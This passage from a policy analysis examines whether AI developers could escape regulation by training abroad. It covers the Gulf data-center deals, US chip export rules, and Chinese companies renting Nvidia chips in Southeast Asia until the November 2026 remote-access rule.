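A company that helps write the rules can also make them more lenient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

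Asking for rules commits a company to as little as threatening to leave does. According to TechRadar, none of the leading companies that endorsed a slower pace in September had named a model it would delay as a result. But their requests make it harder for them to claim later that similar rules would drive them out. Smaller developers that haven't asked for these rules could still threaten to leave, and they would have more reason to actually leave if a law's fixed costs fell heavily on them.

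## The Gulf data-center deals: an escape from regulation or an extension of American control?

The oil-rich states of the Persian Gulf have cheap energy and large investment funds, and since 2025 the US government has let them import large numbers of American AI chips. A developer that wanted to escape American regulation would find few other places with enough electricity and money to host it. But American companies will run many of the new data centers, and the US government decides who gets the chips. The projects could therefore let developers avoid a future American restriction, or they could bring more of the world's computing under the US government's control.

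### What the deals include

The largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi that the American and Emirati presidents unveiled on May 15, 2025. G42, an AI company backed by the Emirati state, would build 5 GW of data-center capacity there for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW project whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Its first 200 MW will probably hold about 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*.

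Those 200 MW were due in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). That October they were almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. By early December, there was no public sign that they had opened.

Saudi Arabia's projects run through Humain, which belongs to the country's sovereign wealth fund and the oil company Aramco. Humain had Nvidia and AMD systems running in September, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). It aims to have 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Its expanded deal with Nvidia covers at most 84 MW, or 5% of that target, but purchases from AMD and Qualcomm cover some of the rest. An unnamed American customer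 will get 50 of the 84 MW, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

On November 23, 2026, the United States agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 200,000 would go to data centers that American companies operate, and the rest to QAI, Qatar's national AI company. At the 2 to 3.3 kW per chip implied by the Stargate and Humain figures, 300,000 chips would draw 0.6 to 1 GW.

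| Project | Planned size | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abu Dhabi campus, including Stargate UAE | 5 GW | Layout under review |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | First 200 MW almost finished in October |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 3 GW by 2030 | Some systems running, 100 MW under construction at one new site |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips, or roughly 0.6–1 GW | Exports agreed in November |

As in Johor, the plans are much larger than what exists. EnterpriseAM, citing the property firm JLL, reports that the whole Middle East has about 1 GW of data-center capacity and another 2.2 GW under construction. That 2.2 GW is about 6% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects will open in the United States in 2027 alone.

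### What drew the developers

No developer appears to have named looser AI rules as its reason for building in the Gulf. Rod Solaimani, who handles OpenAI's partnerships in the region, said the company's talks with Emirati officials began in 2023 and covered whether there would be enough chips and energy, and which countries had the vision and ability to use AI, according to WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026).

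Such statements are weak evidence. Solaimani was praising a business partner to the UAE's state news agency, and a company that needs American permission to export chips is unlikely to say that it wants to escape American regulation.

There was little American AI regulation to escape when the two presidents unveiled the campus. Trump had rescinded several of his predecessor's AI safety measures four months earlier, and the state data-center freezes came more than a year later. The Qatar deal came after those freezes, but the Commerce Department traces it to an economic agreement from May 2025.

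Access to power is a more convincing explanation. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE went from announcement to near completion in about 17 months. That construction speed isn't unusual, but a developer in the United States might have waited longer than that just for power. The UAE's capacity is also limited. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

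Gulf money probably matters too, since a developer might build in Abu Dhabi partly to please investors. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Funds in the region are reportedly discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20–30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Building there doesn't seem to be a condition of getting the money, though. MGX co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, and Anthropic isn't among the American companies that the Commerce Department has approved by name to receive chips in the UAE.

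The U.S. Department of Commerce also emphasized the UAE's location, within 3,200 km of nearly half the world's people. But a nearby data center would make little difference to most chatbot users.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

In March 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The attack damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and their services were still disrupted six months later (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its Emirati zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also said they had struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain and claimed it had helped American military intelligence.

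A month after the March attack, Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target in a video. The site is next to an air base that houses American aircraft. Stan relays a Reuters report that the UAE is now planning a network of smaller sites instead of a single campus. Some of the sites may be underground, and they may have air defenses around them. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and couldn't establish whether the government had approved the new plan.

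The risk of an attack could cancel out the savings from cheap electricity. Suppose a company puts the $8.6 billion cluster from the earlier example in the Gulf, and that there is a 2% chance each year that an attack destroys it. The expected loss is

0.02 × $8.6 billion = $172 million a year

The cluster's 196 MW of computing equipment would use about 1.7 billion kilowatt-hours a year. To make up for the risk, electricity would have to be 10 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper, roughly the whole price that American industrial customers pay. The 2% figure is invented, and the strikes in March damaged data centers but may not have destroyed them. But if companies think the risk is close to this high, they must be going to the Gulf for something other than cheap power, such as getting power sooner or attracting investors.

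Splitting the campus would also make it less suitable for frontier training, which most developers still prefer to do in one place. The Abu Dhabi project might therefore host less frontier training than one would expect of a 5 GW campus.

### How the United States came to allow the exports

The US government used to block large sales of AI chips to the Gulf because it feared the chips would end up in China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have allowed more sales but limited how much computing American companies could place abroad. A company using the rule's main approval for large cloud providers would have had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing in the United States and 18 close allies, and no more than 7% in any other single country. None of the Gulf states were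 among the 18 allies.

These limits would have been a serious obstacle to the Abu Dhabi campus. Measured roughly in power, a company that wanted 200 MW there would have needed

200 MW ÷ 0.07 = 2,857 MW

of AI computing worldwide. To place a whole gigawatt there, it would have needed about 14 GW, more than any company had at the time.

The Commerce Department abandoned the rule on May 13, 2025, and the presidents unveiled the campus two days later. The first Gulf deals therefore came after the United States dropped a limit on building abroad. It had not imposed a limit on building at home, so if the deals drew computing away from the United States, an American restriction on AI was not the cause.

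The US government's first approvals, in 2025, were modest, letting G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which would draw about 70 MW. In July 2026 it gave the UAE much wider access through a new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), which moved the country into a group made up mostly of close American allies. The UAE is the only member of that group that doesn't belong to any of the international export control regimes, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026).

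For AI chips, however, the rule kept the license requirement and exempted only certain recipients:

- Emirati government agencies
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, including their subsidiaries

Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. The department said it intended to look favorably on applications involving MGX.

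Saudi Arabia has narrower access than the UAE. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that the UAE now has a standing legal status, while Saudi Arabia has a license that the United States can revoke for a particular product or user. She thinks the UAE's closer defense ties and more visible enforcement may explain the difference. The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE and credited the country with helping American operations against Iran.

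### The clause about G42

G42 and Core42 may lose their exemption on April 6, 2027. Under the Federal Register text, they will have to apply to keep it if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. But under a note in the same text, the exemption expires automatically on that date unless the department gives notice otherwise. Read literally, the note means the two companies would need the department's agreement to keep it even if they had become American.

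The rule doesn't define "US company", so G42 might only have to register in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority of its shares to an American firm. It has held exploratory talks about such a sale, according to a Bloomberg report cited by EnterpriseAM. American experts on export controls told the newsletter that they had never seen such a clause and didn't know whether to take it seriously.

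The government's purpose in setting the deadline is unclear. The deadline lets it cut off sales if, for instance, G42's technology reaches China. It could also give the government leverage in talks about the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has pledged to invest in the United States. Or the administration may want a stake in G42, like the one it took in the chipmaker Intel.

Becoming American would hurt the part of G42's business that sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want computing beyond the reach of foreign law. G42 could no longer promise that, because the CLOUD Act would apply to it. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring the company.

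If the exemption lapses, G42 would need a license for new chips. The clause does not require G42 to give up the chips it already has.

### What the United States can still control

For now, the evidence fits an extension of American control better than an escape from it. The UAE reserved the Abu Dhabi campus for American cloud companies and providers that both governments accept. Two-thirds of Qatar's chips are for American operators. American companies would remain subject to the export and emergency powers discussed earlier.

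The hosts also have no good substitute for American chips. No rival yet matches Nvidia's latest chips for training, according to EnterpriseAM, and chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same approvals. Huawei Cloud has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023, so a host could threaten to turn to China. But Huawei's largest known data center has far less computing power than the leading American ones.

Emirati companies are also putting money and computing within American jurisdiction. Core42 is expanding its site in New York State from 18 to 60 MW and has leased 20 MW in Minneapolis. The US government could freeze these assets in a dispute.

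How well American control would hold depends on the restriction. If the United States froze new data centers at home but left its export rules alone, the eight approved companies could send their next chips to the UAE without a license. Doing so would move computing abroad at almost no extra cost, though it would carry the risk of war. If the United States instead capped the size of training runs for American companies everywhere, the cap would still apply to OpenAI even if it moved the chips to Abu Dhabi.

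The government could also close the route to the UAE quickly. The July rule took effect the day the department released it, without public comment, and the department could presumably reverse it just as fast.

### When a host could refuse

An export ban doesn't remove chips that have already arrived. Abu Dhabi will probably have about 100,000 advanced chips once the first phase of Stargate UAE opens, enough to finish the earlier example run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in under five months. If Qatar received all 300,000 of its chips and then lost a fifth of the remaining chips each year, it would still have about 154,000 after three years.

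To use the chips against American wishes, a host country would have to seize most of them from American companies, find researchers who could train a frontier model, and accept that it might never receive another American chip. It would also risk its military protection while Iran was threatening its data centers. Refusing to copy an American restriction would be much easier. G42 could keep training on its own chips, and so could the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models.

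Withholding new chips would be less effective if the United States halted frontier training at a fixed level, because a Gulf developer, like any other outsider, could then catch up using the chips it already had. The resulting growth would be substitution, and American control over new chips would do little to prevent it.

The hosts also have political influence. G42's investors include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, which both want its chip supply to continue. A cap could make MGX's shares in American developers less valuable, so MGX has a reason to lobby against one. These stakes seem small, at least in Anthropic, where no Gulf investor owns the 5% that would require disclosure.

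An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, and Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals. They said before the November elections that they would investigate if they won control of Congress.

The UAE's access grew quickly, from a quota of 35,000 chips for G42 to license-free purchases within about a year. That could reflect the UAE's growing leverage or be a reward for its help against Iran. Either way, the US government gave up the chance to review each sale. Freifeld reports that a former Commerce Department official said the administration would no longer have room for internal debate over such licenses.

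Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that the Gulf is gaining autonomy by making itself part of America's computing network. He told EnterpriseAM that there is a "lock-in effect" between the region and the large American cloud companies, and he doubts that even a Democratic Congress would fully reverse the cooperation. If he is right, a future president could find it difficult to cut off the Gulf's supply of chips.

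The United States has the most bargaining power before the chips arrive. It could require a host to accept any future limits on training as a condition of the sale. The security terms that the U.S. Department of Commerce announced for Qatar cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identities, but the announcement mentions no limit on the models trained there.

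## Chinese developers' use of AI chips abroad

Some Chinese companies have trained their most advanced AI models in foreign data centers because American rules keep the best chips out of China. This is the closest precedent for restrictions on computing in one country moving frontier training to another. Researchers could stay in Beijing and train the models on rented chips in Malaysia.

### Which companies went abroad

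In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Its sources were unnamed people with direct knowledge of the arrangements, according to TechSpot. Techzine reports that these people said the training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also concludes that both companies seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

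Two smaller cases are more specific. The Wall Street Journal found that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, had rented about 2,300 chips in Indonesia in a deal worth about $100 million, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. ByteDance used more than 2,000 chips in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary that provided 73% of British cloud company Nscale's 2025 revenue. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) traces this deal through company filings, so its account doesn't depend on unnamed sources.

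| Company | Location | Chips | Reported use | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere in the region | Nvidia, number unknown | Training language models | Unnamed sources |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300, in 32 GB200 racks | Unclear | Wall Street Journal report |
| ByteDance | Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | Unclear | Company filings |

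Most reports emphasize training, but Chinese developers probably also use some of the rented chips to run finished models. A chip industry insider told Yicai Global that if Southeast Asia's data centers stopped serving China, the region couldn't use all the text they generate (*SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, 2026). No public estimate shows how much of the capacity is used for training and how much for running finished models.

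### Why renting was mostly legal

Before November 2026, American export rules generally prohibited sending advanced chips to China, or to a Chinese company anywhere else, without a license. But Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Alibaba couldn't buy a rack of Nvidia's best chips for its own data center in Johor, but a Malaysian company could buy the rack and rent it to Alibaba.

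This gap came from the Commerce Department's advice that renting out computing isn't an export, which cloud companies had relied on for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. News emerged in 2024 that ByteDance was renting advanced Nvidia chips from the American company Oracle, according to ServerNews. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

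The gap may have been narrower than companies assumed. According to WilmerHale, the Commerce Department now says an existing rule already required a license if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data center's computing. That rule might have covered INF Tech's deal, since the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the department's claims about past deals contestable.

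### Attempts to close the gap

The Carnegie Endowment argues that the department could have restricted foreign rentals much earlier by attaching conditions to chip export licenses. It thinks officials held back because they didn't yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department explicit authority to license remote use of chips as it licenses exports. The Senate has its own version, but neither had become law by mid-November. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January. In June, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, a milder bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

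The department then acted without a new law. Its November 19 rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center abroad that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take about 53 years to complete the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, but only about four months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training.

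A Chinese company might try to stay below the limit by renting a little computing from each of many data centers. But the rule counts linked data centers together, so the sites could not be linked, and training one large model across them would be very hard. The rule also covers rentals through intermediaries and chips already abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data center won't say who its customers are, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping.

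| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House, not known to have passed the Senate |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June |
| November rule | In force, with public comments open until January 19, 2027 |
| Licenses for data centers already serving Chinese companies | Due by February 17, 2027 |

The rule exempts systems that only recommend content or products, so ByteDance could still use rented chips to choose which TikTok videos to show. Above the limit, it would need a license to use them for a chatbot. Because the rule applies to exports, it doesn't seem to cover chips that never leave the United States. Affected companies could also challenge the rule in court, given the doubts about the department's authority.

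Smuggling is a separate way to get AI chips. The US Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report it, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

### How much computing Chinese companies rent

ServerNews reports that IFP estimates China has access to computing equal to 4.6 million H100s in 2026, including about 1 million through foreign cloud services. Computing rented abroad is therefore about 22% of the total, and equal to 28% of the computing inside China. Southeast Asia hosts about two-thirds of this rented computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*.

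These figures are uncertain. IFP calls the overseas computing "hard to measure", because cloud companies rarely reveal their customers, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). The documented deals support only a small part of the estimate. Each chip in Indonesia and Norway does roughly 2.5 times as much work as an H100, so together they equal about 11,000 H100s, or about 1% of the estimated million.

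The investment bank Natixis estimates that 32% of live data-center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. These figures include data centers for ordinary cloud services and video, so they don't measure AI chips or AI training.

China needs the chips in foreign data centers far more than it needs the buildings. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 GW of data centers in China. Even if Chinese companies used all of Johor's 1.1 GW, they would add less than 5% to that capacity.

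The computing that Chinese companies rent abroad is modest compared with a leading American developer's resources. Matching a million H100s would take about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which would draw about 780 MW. Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic has about 1,037 MW for computing equipment, so if it were filled with GB300s, it could provide more computing than Chinese companies rent abroad in total. The comparison is rough because Amazon uses its own chips there, which may do less work per watt.

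Estimates of America's overall lead over China in AI computing also vary. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites figures that imply a fivefold lead in total AI computing and perhaps a tenfold lead in high-performance clusters. IFP estimates about a 16-fold lead in training computing.

The rented computing would have mattered more in the future. Before the November rule, IFP expected it to reach 2.8 million H100s' worth by the end of 2027, out of a total of 8.8 million. That means renting abroad would have supplied

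(2.8 − 1.0) ÷ (8.8 − 4.6) = 43%

of the growth in China's computing. Much of the displacement would therefore have been diversion.

### How much of the renting the restriction caused

Chinese companies would have used some computing in Southeast Asia even without American export controls. ByteDance has many TikTok users there, and Chinese cloud companies serve local businesses. Chen Jingwei, a data-center expert, told Yicai Global that Chinese internet companies were building in the region both to meet local demand from online shopping and to get around the export ban. According to CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, one of the main reasons for the region's growth is that rules require companies to keep data in the country.

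James Chai of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore says Chinese demand explains the enormous scale of the region's data centers, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 12 tỷ USD đơn hàng chip Nvidia*. This is compatible with Chen's view, since Chinese demand includes both motives.

The case that the restriction caused the move is stronger for training, which doesn't have to be near users and which increased abroad after the H20 restriction. But the Chinese government may also have pushed companies abroad. Lee reports in *Chinese AI giants bypass US chip curbs with Southeast Asian compute hubs* that Beijing ordered Chinese companies to stop using foreign hardware to develop models. A company that still wanted Nvidia chips therefore had another reason to use them outside China.

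Calculating a leakage rate also requires knowing how much computing China would have had at home without the controls. The next table shows the rate for three hypothetical amounts, using IFP's estimates of 3.6 million H100 equivalents at home and 1 million abroad.

| Computing at home without the controls | Reduction at home | Leakage rate if the controls caused all the renting | If they caused half |
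| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | 1.4 million | 71% | 36% |
| 8 million | 4.4 million | 23% | 11% |
| 16 million | 12.4 million | 8% | 4% |

The first row seems least likely. Chinese technology companies have plenty of money and, without controls, could have bought Nvidia's best chips for years, so the leakage rate is probably well below 100%. But nobody knows how many chips they would have bought or how many Nvidia could have supplied, so the data can't establish whether the rate is closer to 10% or 50%.

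### Whether renting made up for the restriction

Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind American ones, according to IFP, despite the 16-fold difference in training computing. That difference remains even with access to rented chips, so computing alone can't explain how Chinese developers have stayed so close. The short gap between the models therefore doesn't by itself show that renting largely defeated the controls. IFP considers distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, one of the main reasons the lag is so short. China has rejected American accusations that its developers do this aggressively.

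The November rule offers a better test because it could take away the rented chips. Within about ten days, Reuters reported that the Chinese startup Z.AI was behind schedule on its next flagship model. Another startup, Moonshot AI, warned that losing overseas computing could lengthen the time between major releases from six months to more than a year, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). "It sets everyone back in China," said Martin Lau, Tencent's president.

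These statements suggest that the rented chips were very important to some developers, but it's too early to rely on the statements. Moonshot was making a prediction, and it has an interest in keeping its access. The rule was also too new to explain a long delay at Z.AI, especially because data centers with existing Chinese customers had until February to get a license. Some suppliers may have become cautious sooner. An unnamed industry insider told Yicai Global that Nvidia had temporarily stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

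Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts, according to AsiaOne's unnamed sources. The sources say domestic production can't keep up with demand, and three of them expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. If Chinese suppliers could deliver enough equally good chips, the rule would only change where the companies trained their models.

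The loss of rented chips would not account for all of this. The same rule also restricted the domestic alternative, by making it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign manufacturers.

Analysts disagree about the longer term. Industry executives and analysts told Reuters that relying on Chinese chips could slow model development, and that these chips might never catch up with Nvidia's. The industry insider quoted by Yicai Global expects the big companies to keep building with Chinese chips even if progress is slower and less profitable, because none of them dares to fall behind. He thinks this will speed up the growth of China's chip industry.

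Renting chips abroad probably weakened the effect of the American controls without eliminating it. Some developers gained access to chips they couldn't get at home, but China still had far less computing power than the United States.

### How an AI safety restriction would differ

The Chinese government didn't forbid its companies from training frontier models, so they risked little by training abroad. They could keep their offices, researchers and Chinese customers. In the earlier formula, lost markets (V) and penalties (P) were close to zero, and renting chips made the cost of moving (M) small too.

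A government that restricted frontier training for safety reasons would probably also try to stop its companies from doing it abroad. An American developer that rented chips in Malaysia to escape a ban at home could face prosecution, and it would need to explain to American customers where its new model came from. Moving training abroad should therefore be harder than it was for Alibaba. But enforcement would depend on finding out who was renting the chips, which IFP struggled to do even for the largest Chinese companies.

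The United States also had unusual power over the host countries because their data centers needed American chips. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Malaysia told its operators to follow the November rule within two weeks. Malaysia had good reason to do so, since the rule allows penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. This supports the view that a coalition can contain countries that never join it, as long as it controls their chip supply. The EU couldn't do the same if it banned frontier training on its own, because it doesn't control Nvidia's chip sales to Malaysia.

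Even so, the United States took four years after its first chip restrictions to use this power against foreign rentals. By then, Chinese companies may have had computing power abroad equal to a million H100s. WilmerHale sees signs that officials were divided over the rule until the end. A government imposing a safety restriction could face the same conflict between enforcing it and selling chips.

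The aims would also differ. The United States wanted to limit only China's computing, so the November rule has worked as intended if a Malaysian data center replaces a Chinese tenant with an American one. That change wouldn't address concerns about frontier AI wherever it is built, because the new tenant could still use the same chips to train a dangerous model.
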